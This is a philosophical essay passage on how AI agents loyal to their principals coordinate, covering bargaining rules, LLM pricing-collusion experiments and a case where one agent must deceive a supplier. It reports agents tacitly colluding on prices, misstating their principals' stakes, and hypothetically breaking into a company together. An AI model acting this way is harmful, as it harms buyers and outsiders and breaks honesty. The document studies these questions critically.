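Preferences about results aren't enough, as an example shows. Two players each choose left, middle or right. Each wins 1 if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right. Otherwise they win nothing. A Kantian chooses left, because it is the only action that wins if both take it.

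Suppose the Kantian thinks the other player is equally likely to choose left or middle. Then left has an even chance of winning and middle has none. If the Kantian instead thinks the other player is equally likely to choose middle or right, middle has an even chance and left has none. The Kantian chooses left in both cases, and no consistent ranking of the chances of winning can explain both choices.

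This weakens the claim that a Kantian agent is loyal to Ada's ends. Her agent still considers only her benefit, but it judges actions by what she would get in an imagined situation, and it will sometimes choose an action that it expects to bring her nothing. Salonia also argues that we shouldn't measure the welfare of players with Kantian preferences by their material results. That matters less for hired agents, because the benefits that count are Ada's and Ben's, and neither of them needs to have such preferences.

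#### Equal sacrifices

The left-middle-right example also depends on labels. If we swapped the names of middle and right for one player, both could win by choosing the action with the same name, whichever it was. Salonia proposes a rule that avoids this problem. Each player starts from their favourite outcome, considers giving up some benefit, and imagines the other player giving up the same amount from theirs. In symmetric games, any action that is best under this rule when players universalize fully is also best for a simple Kantian.

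The equal-sacrifice rule can still be wasteful in other games. Suppose a couple get 2 and 1 if they meet at one event, 1 and 2 if they meet at the other, and nothing if they miss each other. Under the rule, each independently goes to their own favourite half the time, and each gets 0.75 on average. If they always met at the same event, even the partner who preferred the other one would get 1.

In the service example, Ada would like her agent to contribute 1 and Ben's to contribute as much as possible. She gives up s²/2 if her agent contributes s more than 1, and Ben gives up t²/2 if his contributes t more than 9. Their sacrifices are equal when s equals t, so k is 1. Ada's agent then contributes 2 and Ben's contributes 18, as under the additive rule, and Ben ends up far worse off than without cooperation.

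If we now measure Ben's benefits in units nine times as large, a unit of the service counts as 1 for each principal. Ben's sacrifice then counts as t²/18, and equal sacrifices require t to be three times s. The agents contribute 4 and 12, as in the multiplicative rule, and this time Ada loses. The result no longer depends on how the actions are named, but it does depend on the units in which we compare the two principals.

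Salonia accepts that the rule relies on comparing people's benefits, and replies that every form of universalization compares people's actions or their benefits. This seems right, and it fits Sher's point that Kantian optimization needs some standard beyond people's preferences. But this defence gives Ada and Ben no reason to accept one scale over another.

### What should the team want?

A team reasoner must rank joint plans, though it doesn't need a universalization function. Bacharach left the choice of team utility open, and Sugden requires only that every member benefit. When the stakes are unequal, how the gains are divided depends largely on what the team is trying to achieve.

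| What the team tries to achieve | Contributions (Ada's agent, Ben's agent) | Ada gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest total | 10, 10 | −30 | 130 |
| The largest total that leaves neither worse off than without cooperation | 3.62, 12.43 | 9.5 | 67.2 |
| The most for whoever gets less | 2, 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Equal gains over no cooperation, as large as possible | 2.79, 14.03 | 12.9 | 52.9 |
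| The largest product of the two gains | 3.08, 13.33 | 11.7 | 58.9 |

#### Adding up the benefits

A total makes sense only if a unit of benefit means the same for both principals. If we again measured Ben's benefits in units nine times as large, the plan with the largest total would be 2 and 18 instead of 10 and 10, even though neither principal's preferences had changed.

If the benefits are amounts of money, adding them is easier to justify, but then Ben could also pay Ada. When both agents contribute 10, any payment between 39.5 and 80.5 would leave both principals better off than without cooperation. A payment of 60 would give Ada 30 and Ben 70, so each would gain 20.5. Such payments would change the game, and without them, maximizing the total helps Ben at Ada's expense.

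Adding a rule that nobody may lose doesn't help much. The team then chooses the plan in the table's second row, where Ben gets the whole gain of 17.7 and Ada gains nothing, though she more than triples her contribution.

Sugden's standard for mutual benefit, which is what each member could guarantee alone, is weaker still. Ada could get at most 0.5 if Ben's agent contributed nothing, and Ben could get at most 40.5 if Ada's contributed nothing. In the ticket example, this standard was the same as the non-cooperative outcome, but here it is lower for both principals. The multiplicative plan gives Ada 8 and Ben 72, so it meets the standard even though Ada would rather the agents didn't cooperate.

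#### Measuring mutual advantage

Jurgis Karpus and Mantas Radzvilas propose that a team should aim for the outcome with the greatest mutual advantage, measured by something other than simply adding up payoffs. One measure of this kind expresses each principal's gain as a share of the most that principal could gain while leaving the other at least as well off as without cooperation. The team then chooses the outcome that makes the smaller of the two shares as large as possible.

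Ada could gain at most 4.09 and Ben at most 17.69. If the agents contribute 3.08 and 13.33, each principal gets about 53 per cent of their maximum, and no plan gives both a larger share. Changing the units of Ben's benefits would multiply his gain and his maximum by the same factor, so the shares would not change.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a standard answer to bargaining problems, also divides gains this way. John Nash's solution instead maximizes the product of the gains. It doesn't depend on the units either, because doubling Ben's numbers would double the product for every plan and leave the ranking of the plans unchanged.

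In this example, Nash's solution gives the same plan. An efficient plan has t = 9/s, so the product of the gains is 101.25 − 4.5s³ − 364.5/s³. This is greatest when s³ = 9, which is also the condition the Kantian agents reached by counting from the non-cooperative level. A Kantian agent that never considers the other principal's gain can thus reach the same plan as a bargainer who weighs both gains.

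Whether the Kantian plan matches Nash's solution depends on the costs. The two would differ if one agent's cost for its extra contribution rose with the square of the amount and the other's with the cube. Both solutions also depend on what happens if bargaining fails. If the fallback were the 0.5 and 40.5 that the principals can guarantee themselves, instead of the non-cooperative outcome, Nash's solution would give Ada about 9.05 and Ben about 68.7, and Ada would again do worse than if the agents had not cooperated.

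#### Fairness

Ben gains more than four times as much as Ada in Nash's solution, which may seem unfair. But equality could mean equal contributions (the first row of the table), equal net benefits (the third row) or equal gains (the fourth row), and each leads to a different plan.

We also can't rely on giving each agent a taste for fairness. In a well-known model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people dislike having less than others and, to some extent, having more. Suppose each agent maximizes its own principal's benefit minus half the gap between the two principals' benefits. Ada's agent stops contributing, because each unit it contributes brings Ben 9 and so widens the gap. Ben's agent raises its contribution only from 9 to 10. Ada then gets 10 and Ben gets 40, compared with 9.5 and 49.5 before. Two agents that each dislike inequality can therefore miss a plan that would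 help both principals.

A team with a fairness objective would coordinate better, but Ben might not want his agent to join it. If the team aimed for equal net benefits, he would get 18, and he could do much better by telling his agent to act alone. Plans that benefit both principals have an advantage for hired agents because each agent can justify them to its own principal.

That doesn't make the non-cooperative outcome a fair starting point. Ada gets 9.5 there, 9 of which comes from what Ben's agent contributes. Ben could reasonably complain that measuring gains from this level ignores what he already does for her. Ada could reply that his agent contributes those 9 units for his benefit and would do so even if she didn't exist.

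### When one agent is abler than the other

If both agents know the stakes and have agreed on a rule, the calculation is easy, so it hardly matters which agent reasons better. The better reasoner can gain an advantage earlier, when the agents establish what the stakes are and what baseline to measure gains from.

Suppose the agents have agreed to count from the non-cooperative level, and Ben's agent convinces Ada's that Ben gains only 6 from each unit. They then count from 1 and 6 instead of 1 and 9, and contribute 2.82 and 9.30. Ben gets 65.8, 6.9 more than if his agent had been honest. Ada gets 8.15, less than the 9.5 she would have got if the agents had never tried to cooperate. The rule guarantees that she does at least as well as at the reference point, but the false report led the agents to use the wrong one.

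Ada's agent could do the same. If it convinced Ben's agent that Ada gained only 0.5 from each unit, she would get 12.6 and Ben 50.9. Each principal therefore benefits from an agent that is good at hiding its principal's stake and working out the other's.

Li and Shirado's experiment with mixed groups showed that a stronger reasoner can profit from a more cooperative partner. But the players had equal stakes and no principals, so the experiment doesn't show how much a principal would gain by hiring the stronger reasoner. Training against leakage, like that of Huang and colleagues, could also give one side an advantage. If only Ben's agent had such training, it might learn Ada's true stake while hiding Ben's.

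The agents could use what each contributed before they began to cooperate as the baseline, instead of relying on claims. But an agent that expected this could contribute less beforehand. If Ben's agent cut its contribution from 9 to 6 for one period, Ben would lose 4.5 in that period and then gain 6.9 in every period of cooperation. Ada's agent could guard against this by using older records, if it had them and thought to check them.

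## Sellers' pricing agents: a team that leaves out those it harms

Ada and Ben could quarrel over how to share the gains from a joint plan, but their plans harmed nobody else. Many joint plans do harm outsiders, meaning people who are affected by the plan but whose interests the team doesn't count. For example, the same reasoning that helps fishers preserve a fishery can help sellers fix prices at buyers' expense.

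Suppose two sellers offer the same product, and each has a loyal agent that decides how much to produce. Production costs nothing, and each unit sells for 12 − Q, where Q is total output. If an agent produces q, its seller earns q(12 − Q).

A fisher who worked E hours had a net benefit of E(60 − S), where S was the total hours everyone worked, so this is the same kind of game with different numbers and labels. Sloev and Lianos group shared resources, public goods and competition over quantities (Cournot competition) into a single class of games.

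When each agent does the best it can for its own seller, they produce 4 each. If both produce the same amount q, each seller earns q(12 − 2q), which is greatest when q is 3, so Kantian agents produce 3 each. A team that wanted the largest combined profit would also produce 6 in total.

| Output each | Price | Profit each | Buyers' surplus | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Kantian) | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
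| 4 (non-cooperative) | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 6 (largest total) | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Buyers' surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for what they buy, minus what they do pay. When the agents cut each seller's output from 4 to 3, the sellers together gain 4 and the buyers lose 14. The buyers pay 2 more for each of the 6 units they still buy, and they lose another 2 on the units they no longer buy. The sellers collect the extra 12 but give up 8 in sales.

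In the fishery, cutting everyone's hours from 10 to 6 raised each fisher's catch, so people who ate the fish would have gained too. The sellers' restraint raises their profits only because it makes the product scarcer. Players asking the Kantian question can't distinguish the two cases, because each considers only its own payoff.

The Kantian plan is efficient for the sellers, whose combined profit can never exceed 36. The agents' loyalty keeps the sellers from reaching that profit, but it benefits the buyers. If we count the buyers too, the non-cooperative outcome is also efficient unless people can make side payments, because any output below 8 leaves the buyers with less than 32, and any output above 8 leaves the sellers with less than 32 between them.

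### Who belongs to the "we"?

A joint plan has people who carry it out and people it is meant to benefit. Most of the remedies treat these as the same group.

In Bacharach's theory, who belongs to a team depends on how people see the situation. Two sellers share a market, watch each other and would both gain by producing less. Their game therefore has the strong interdependence that Bacharach expected to encourage group identification. The theory may describe well how cartels form, but it gives no standard for judging that the sellers have drawn their group too narrowly.

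Sugden requires the plan to benefit every member compared with what each could guarantee alone. A seller here can guarantee itself only zero profit, because the other could produce 12 and drive the price to zero. A profit of 18 each therefore passes the test. The test protects the sellers from each other, but it doesn't protect the buyers, because they aren't members of the team.

Roemer takes the players as given. If we added the buyers as players, the simple Kantian question would make no sense, because no action of theirs corresponds to producing 3 units. The multiplicative test doesn't even determine how the sellers divide the market. Any two positive outputs that add up to 6 pass it, including 5 and 1, which would give the smaller seller a profit of only 6.

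What Parfit's revision, R1, requires depends on whom we include when we ask whether loyalty is self-defeating. Among the sellers' agents, loyalty is self-defeating because it brings their principals 16 each instead of 18, so R1 requires them to cut output. If we also include agents who buy for their own principals, the cut doesn't help everyone, and R1 doesn't require it. Parfit could add that common-sense morality already includes duties to strangers, but an agent whose only brief is loyalty has no such duties.

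Regan's cooperators are whoever is ready to cooperate, but they try to improve the consequences for everyone, including people outside the group. If a unit of money does the same good for everybody, two of them would produce 12 units and give them away, so no seller would hire them.

### What pricing agents do in experiments

Sellers usually compete repeatedly, and plain loyalty can then be enough to keep prices high. Suppose the other agent produces 3 until somebody produces more, and then produces 4 in every later round. An agent that switches to its best reply, 4.5, gains 2.25 at once but loses 2 in every later round. If it expects at least two more rounds, it serves its seller better by continuing to produce 3.

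Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple learning programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market using Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Kant-Q modifies. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when the sellers' costs or demand differed and when the researchers changed the number of sellers.

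Other researchers have doubted how much this shows about real markets. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learners don't collude if they explore enough, and finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

Language models don't need long training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote itself notes for the next period. The agents weren't told how demand worked and couldn't exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximize the user's long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

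The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. Prices averaged 1.69 with a prompt noting that lower prices usually sell more. They were higher with a prompt that instead repeated the importance of profit, and combined profits came close to a monopolist's.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the second version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and the sellers captured about 43 per cent of the extra profit a monopolist could have made. The newer model still priced above the competitive level, but gained less by doing so than GPT-4 had.

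Agents that choose quantities are closer to the two-seller example, where the Kantian plan raises the price by 50 per cent. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms of different sizes competed, and average prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the Nash level. The four largest firms produced less than in the Nash equilibrium and the smallest produced more, but all five profited. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model firms in markets with several products divided the products among themselves, again without instructions to do so or any direct way to communicate.

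#### When the sellers' agents differ

Real sellers are unlikely to use identical agents with identical instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions one at a time, mostly with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximize profit over a long horizon and "short-sighted" agents to maximize it over a short one.

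| Sellers' agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

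Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market, using the cheapest models from four providers with reasoning at its lowest setting. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, compared with 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. Four GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

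Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices, but it changed which sellers gained. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and the others priced a few cents below it. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. A seller whose agent sets high prices first may therefore be raising its rivals' profits at its own expense. Such an agent serves its seller with a poor sort of loyalty, even if the seller earns more than it would under competition.

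Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that prices also depend on how a seller deploys its model. In their hardest test, the sellers' products were identical and the cheaper seller took every customer. Agents that saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and set one price each period could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results and occasionally chose probabilities for different prices moved towards the competitive level. Inspecting a seller's model and prompt is therefore not enough to predict its prices. The paper avoids the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

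### Team reasoning, fear of retaliation or habit?

High prices alone don't reveal how the agents reason. A team reasoner would charge a high price because it was part of the best joint plan for the sellers. A loyal agent might charge the same price for fear of retaliation, and a program with a learned habit might charge it because that had been profitable before. Researchers have to change the conditions to tell these explanations apart.

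One way to do this is to change the partner. Team reasoners that knew they were facing other team reasoners could cooperate with a stranger from the first round. In a test described in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), pairs of Q-learners trained together for two million steps, then met agents from other pairs with learning switched off. An index of collusion fell from 0.669 to 0.134. When Calvano and colleagues let rematched agents keep learning, the agents coordinated again, but only after tens of thousands more periods.

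*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) likewise found that collusion broke down outside training, and attributed this to the agents' learning having fitted the original rival too closely. Agents that could respond only to their own past prices sometimes kept colluding, because they had learned simpler patterns. These results suggest that Q-learners acquire mutually profitable habits, mostly fitted to a particular partner, and the method includes no step in which they work out a plan for the pair.

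Language models are harder to judge because they write down reasons. To test whether these reasons affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset a run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by a similar amount.

So worries about price wars are part of the explanation, but perhaps a small part, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war. The worry in the sentences the researchers inserted is also about lost profit and thin margins for the agent's own seller, which fits loyal reasoning in a repeated game better than team reasoning.

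The short-sighted agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment provide a stronger test, though not an intended one. A team that cared only about this period's combined profit would still charge a high price, because a high price maximizes combined profit in a single period too. Two short-sighted agents priced at the competitive level instead, so they probably weren't reasoning as a team. Fish and colleagues' results support this less clearly, because telling agents to prefer earlier profit hardly changed their prices (1.685 on average, compared with 1.689). But preferring earlier profit is much weaker than caring only about the current period.

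Fear of retaliation doesn't explain everything either. In Lee's settled markets, Gemini lowered its own price in response to only about one in five new price cuts, which is a weak deterrent. The models that priced just below Gemini weren't doing equal parts in a joint plan. Lee treats the agents' written plans only as descriptions, because a model's stated reasons need not match how it reached its answer. Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments don't identify how the models think.

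*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna that tested whether high prices would survive the replacement of a seller's agent. The pilot gave no usable result because new agents did not price competitively by default. If newcomers price high anyway, high prices don't show that the agents have formed a team.

Agents that can talk sometimes propose a joint plan. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a report by Andon Labs, which has AI agents run simulated vending businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". This is explicit coordination, but an agent aiming only to benefit its own business could make the same proposal. Keeping to the common price when it could safely undercut the others in secret would be stronger evidence of team reasoning.

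The experiments so far show coordination but do not establish that team reasoning causes it. In-group effects between copies of a model could also explain it, although Lee reports an experiment in which pairs of the same model colluded no more strongly than mixed pairs.

Agents that aren't selling anything could also act together against an outsider. Suppose several agents undergoing a security test broke into an outside company's systems together. The company would suffer the same harm whether or not the agents had reasoned as a team, and the break-in alone wouldn't show that they had, since each might have joined in to improve its own result.

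### Limits that would protect buyers

#### Counting everyone affected

The sellers' agents could include the buyers in team utility. If profits and buyers' surplus count equally, the total to maximize is 12Q − Q²/2, which rises until output Q reaches 12 and the price falls to zero. Each seller would then lose its entire profit of 16, and any seller with fixed costs would go out of business, so an agent that accepted this plan would no longer be loyal in any useful sense.

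The team could give buyers less weight than sellers. If it gives a unit of profit the weight 1 and a unit of buyers' surplus the weight v, its best output is 12/(2 − v). When v is one half, output is 8, the same as loyal agents produce with no concern for buyers. Buyers are therefore better off with the team than with loyal agents only if v is more than one half.

The agents would also need information they may not have. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, the agents never saw the demand function, so they couldn't have calculated what buyers lost.

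#### Leaving outsiders no worse off

A milder rule would forbid any plan that leaves outsiders worse off than they would be without cooperation. In the two-seller example, buyers keep their surplus of 32 only if output is at least 8, and no plan with that much output gives both sellers more than the 16 each earns without cooperation. The rule therefore leaves the agents with the non-cooperative outcome. Each seller earns 2 less than under price-fixing and the same as under plain loyalty.

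It also allows useful cooperation. Suppose a joint delivery service would make every unit worth 3 more to buyers and cost the sellers 5 each. If they set it up and then compete, the price is 15 − Q and each agent produces 5. Each seller nets 20 instead of 16, and buyers' surplus rises from 32 to 50. Neither seller would set up the service alone, because paying the full 10 would reduce its net from 16 to 15.

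But the sellers could set up the service and also hold output at 4 each. Each would then net 23, and buyers would still have 32. Whether this plan passes depends on the reference point. Buyers are no worse off than if the sellers had not cooperated, but 18 worse off than if the sellers had shared the service and competed. The reference point determines who gets the benefits of cooperation, as it did for Ada and Ben, but here the buyers have no agent taking part.

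The rule can also protect too many people. If a third seller outside the delivery service lost customers to it, a strict version of the rule would forbid the service even if every buyer gained. But competition is supposed to move customers to better offers. A workable rule has to treat a seller who loses customers to a better offer differently from a buyer who pays more because the sellers stopped competing, and the two cases can't be told apart from the payoffs alone.

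#### Obeying the law

Competition law sets a limit for the agents. A loyal agent that obeys the law gives up some profit, but it doesn't have to weigh strangers' interests itself, and it spares its principal the risk of penalties. This limit is the easiest to combine with loyalty, but it leaves open whether an agent is personally responsible for harm caused by a lawful plan.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids any "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Price-fixing agreements are the standard example. The Supreme Court has held that firms don't break this law merely by recognizing their shared interest and following one another's prices, because a violation requires an agreement.

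California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. If two sellers feed each other's prices into the same language model, that might count as a common pricing algorithm, but they would break the law only if there were also a conspiracy or coercion.

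Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. The second term covers firms that knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even without a full agreement, but the EU's Court of Justice allows each firm to adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. Article 101 also exempts some agreements that improve production or distribution if, among other conditions, consumers receive a "fair share" of the benefit. Under the European Commission's 2004 guidelines, this share must at least compensate consumers for any harm, which comes close to the rule that outsiders be no worse off.

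These laws are hard to apply to team reasoning and Kantian optimization, which are attractive partly because people can reach a joint plan without making an agreement. Each of the two sellers' agents can work out, without communicating with the other, that both should produce 3. If both do so, buyers lose the same 14 as they would to a cartel with an explicit agreement, but a prosecutor may find no agreement.

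Authorities can still act on the conditions that make coordination easier. The US Justice Department targeted the sharing of information in its case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents. Keppo and colleagues connect that case with their result on unequal data. A seller also can't expect to be excused because its agent acted independently. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues.

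Instructing an agent to obey the law may not be enough. ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it wouldn't lead a seller into collusion, but agents built on GPT-4 had priced well above the competitive level in their experiment. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to a prompt against colluding. But Lee reports in *Institutional AI* (2026) that when pairs of language-model firms chose quantities, a prohibition in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, while an outside system that enforced the rules did.

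## A joint plan in which one agent must wrong someone

When sellers' agents restrict output, they all do the same thing and each contributes to the harm, but other joint plans leave the wrongdoing to one member. Suppose three agents buy packaging for three small firms. They could pool their orders and honestly ask a supplier for a bulk discount. They would get a bigger discount if agents 2 and 3 cancelled their existing orders and agent 1 then falsely told the supplier that a rival had offered all three firms a lower price. If agent 1 refuses to lie after the others have cancelled, the firms have to buy at short notice and pay much more.

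| What happens | Total for the three principals | Each principal gets |
|---|---|---|
| The agents complete the deceptive plan | 10 | 3.33 |
| The agents carry out the honest plan | 8 | 2.67 |
| The agents don't cooperate | 6 | 2 |
| Agent 1 refuses after the others have cancelled | 2 | 0.67 |

The totals leave out the supplier, who is an outsider, so a team that adds up its principals' benefits would choose the lie. The lie also passes Sugden's test of mutual benefit, because every principal gets more than it would without cooperation. Parfit's R1 recommends it too if loyalty is the agents' only aim. The simple Kantian question helps little here because the plan gives the three agents different jobs, and there is no single action for all of them to take.

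### Before the team chooses, or after

Suppose agent 1 accepts the constraint "do not deceive". A constraint forbids an act even when the act would have better results. To apply this constraint, the team can either remove every plan that includes a lie and then choose the best of the rest, or choose the best plan overall and then excuse agent 1 from lying when its turn comes.

If the team removes the deceptive plan before choosing, it follows the honest plan and the principals get 8. If it chooses before removing the deceptive plan, agents 2 and 3 cancel their orders, agent 1 refuses to lie, and the principals get 2. Agent 1 keeps to the constraint either way, but in the second case the principals get less than the 6 they would have got if the agents had never tried to cooperate.

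In Gold and Sugden's version of team reasoning, a filter changes which plans the members compare. An excuse only stops agent 1 from concluding that it should do its part, so agents 2 and 3 still conclude that they should do theirs, even though the plan will fail.

If agents 2 and 3 knew that agent 1 would refuse, they would see that the deceptive plan gives the principals 2 and choose the honest one. The order therefore matters when they are wrong or unsure about agent 1. If agent 1 refuses with probability q, the deceptive plan is worth 10 − 8q on average, which is more than 8 when q is below one quarter. At q = 0.2 it is worth 8.4, so a team that cared only about the principals' total would choose it. The team would then have an 80% chance of deceiving the supplier and a 20% chance of leaving the principals with 2. With a filter, the principals get 8 whatever anyone believes about agent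 1.

The team could also rearrange the steps so that agent 1 has to speak to the supplier before the others cancel. If agent 1 refused, the others could still switch to the honest plan. But agents sometimes discover only halfway through that a plan requires a lie, and no filter can remove a plan that everyone thought was honest. This gives a team some reason to prefer plans that it can abandon with little loss.

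*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, also treats timing as important. It compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline a worrying operation beforehand instead of stopping partway through. In the packaging case, the principals lose 2 if an agent objects before anyone has acted, but 8 if it raises the same objection after the cancellations.

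A filter also has to specify whose lies it covers. Under a narrow filter, each agent rejects only plans in which it would have to lie. Agent 1's objection then removes the deceptive plan, but if agent 1 is happy to lie, nobody objects. A wide filter removes any plan in which any member lies. Whether agents 2 and 3 should accept the wide filter depends on what they are responsible for when another agent lies.

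### Doing one's part in someone else's lie

Suppose agent 1 is willing to lie and the other two agents know it. Those two deceive no one, but they cancel their orders and their principals share the gains.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses cases like this in *Complicity* (2000), including the bombing of Dresden, where each airman could say that his part made almost no difference to the destruction. Kutz replies that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what they do together, whatever difference each made.

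In the packaging case, suppose one cancelled order would have been enough to make agent 1's story believable. Agents 2 and 3 can then each truthfully say that the supplier would have been deceived anyway. If each agent is responsible only for the difference it made, neither is responsible for the deception. On Kutz's view both are, because each cancelled its order as part of a plan to deceive the supplier. This seems right, since otherwise the agents could escape responsibility just by recruiting one more helper than they needed.

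On Kutz's view, someone can gain from the lie without being complicit in it. If the supplier responds by cutting its prices for all customers, a fourth firm that took no part may gain as much as the other three. Agents 2 and 3 would also have a good defence if they had believed the rival's offer was real. Even if all three agents are complicit, they need not be equally to blame, because Agent 1 has to answer for lying and the other two for helping it to lie.

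It may be unclear whether software has intentions in the sense Kutz's argument requires, but we can still ask whether agent 2 cancelled its order because it was relying on the lie. If it did, the argument gives agent 2 its own reason to reject the plan, which supports the wide filter.

In *Group-Based Reasons for Action* (2003), Christopher Woodard argues that the value of something a group could do gives each member a reason to do its part, even if the others won't do theirs. This goes further than Parfit's R3, which requires an agent to expect enough cooperation, and Regan's theory, which has agents cooperate with whoever else is cooperating. Woodard avoids recommending pointless sacrifices by allowing that agents also have ordinary reasons that depend on what their own acts will achieve.

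On this view, agent 2 has a reason to keep its order and do its part in the honest plan, even if the other two are set on lying. Agent 1 also has a reason to be honest, even after the others have cancelled. But the three agents could also carry out the deceptive plan, and its higher total gives each of them a reason to do its part in that. We can't use group-based reasons to choose between the plans until we decide whether the supplier's loss counts. These reasons do explain why refusing to help isn't pointless just because the others will carry on.

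### Integrity and the consequentialist reply

The best-known case of people putting someone else in agent 1's position is in Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). Jim arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a man called Pedro will shoot all twenty.

Williams thinks Jim probably should shoot, but he objects to how easily utilitarians reach this answer. They hold Jim as responsible for the deaths he fails to prevent as for a death he causes. Williams thinks each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do, and that people lose their integrity if they must drop their deepest commitments whenever other people's projects change which action has the best consequences.

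In the packaging case, suppose the supplier loses 3 under the deceptive plan and nothing in the other three outcomes. Counting everyone, the deceptive plan is worth 7 and the honest plan 8, so at the start agent 1 should be honest even if only results matter. Once agents 2 and 3 have cancelled, lying still leads to 7 but refusing leads to 2. By starting without asking, agents 2 and 3 can therefore turn a lie that agent 1 ought not to tell into one that it ought to tell. They have a motive to do so, since each of their principals is 0.67 better off under the deceptive plan than under the honest one.

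A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can accept all this and still say that agent 1 should lie. The others were wrong to start, but agent 1 can't undo that, and refusing would make everyone together 5 worse off just so that agent 1 could avoid lying.

Consequentialists can also avoid the trap. If agent 1 is known never to lie, the others expect to end up with 2 if they cancel, so they choose the honest plan. This supports a filter without appealing to integrity. The filter is harder to defend if the others cancel anyway, since refusing then leaves everyone together 5 worse off. But a refusal might deter other agents from trying the same thing. Everyone together is 1 better off each time a later group chooses the honest plan instead of the deceptive one, so refusing is worthwhile if it changes the choice of more than five groups.

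That calculation may favour refusal for an AI model that many people use. Askell and colleagues observe that Claude's choices are more like policies than single decisions, because many people with different intentions send it similar messages. If a model lied whenever people had arranged for honesty to have bad consequences, they would have a reason to arrange it again.

The consequentialist has a weaker case against agents 2 and 3. If agent 2 could have brought about the honest plan by objecting, then going along with the lie lowered everyone's combined welfare by 1. But if the others would have deceived the supplier anyway, agent 2's help made no difference. Parfit would reply that we should also judge agents 2 and 3 by what they did together, since the lie would have failed if both had kept their orders.

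Williams's argument is harder to apply to a hired agent. A human lawyer has commitments of her own that a client can't ask her to give up, but it isn't clear that a purchasing program has any. Askell and colleagues suggest that firm limits give Claude a stable identity that clever arguments and pressure can't wear away, which is close to what Williams means by integrity. But this is one developer's hope for its own model. And integrity gives agents 2 and 3 a reason to object only if they are committed to not helping liars.

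### When a constraint defeats itself

Constraints are agent-relative. "Do not deceive" requires each agent only to avoid lying itself, so an agent may not lie to prevent others from lying, even when doing so would reduce the total number of lies.

Suppose each of two agents could prevent two lies by strangers if it told one lie itself. If both agents keep to the constraint against lying, the strangers tell four lies. If both break it, the agents tell two lies and the strangers none. The constraint is not collectively self-defeating in Parfit's sense, because when both agents keep to it, neither lies, and so each fully achieves the aim that the constraint gives it. The result is worse only if we also care about lies by strangers.

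A constraint against lying can defeat itself when agents can prevent each other's lies. Suppose each of two agents has scheduled two false messages for tomorrow and can no longer cancel them. Each can still stop both of the other's messages by telling the email provider one lie. The table shows the total number of lies each agent tells, with agent 1's number first.

| | Agent 2 lies to the provider | Agent 2 doesn't |
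|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 lies to the provider** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 doesn't** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are the same as in the case of Charlie and Debbie. If each agent aims to tell as few lies as possible, neither will lie to the provider, and each will tell two lies instead of one.

Under Parfit's R1, both agents should ideally lie to the provider. In practice, under a rule like R3, each should do so only if it believes the other will, since an agent that lies alone tells three lies in total. On Regan's theory, if every lie is equally bad, an agent should lie to the provider even if the other won't, because each such lie adds one and prevents two. Regan's cooperators would also lie to prevent the strangers' lies, whereas Parfit's revision keeps the constraint against lying in that case because it isn't self-defeating there.

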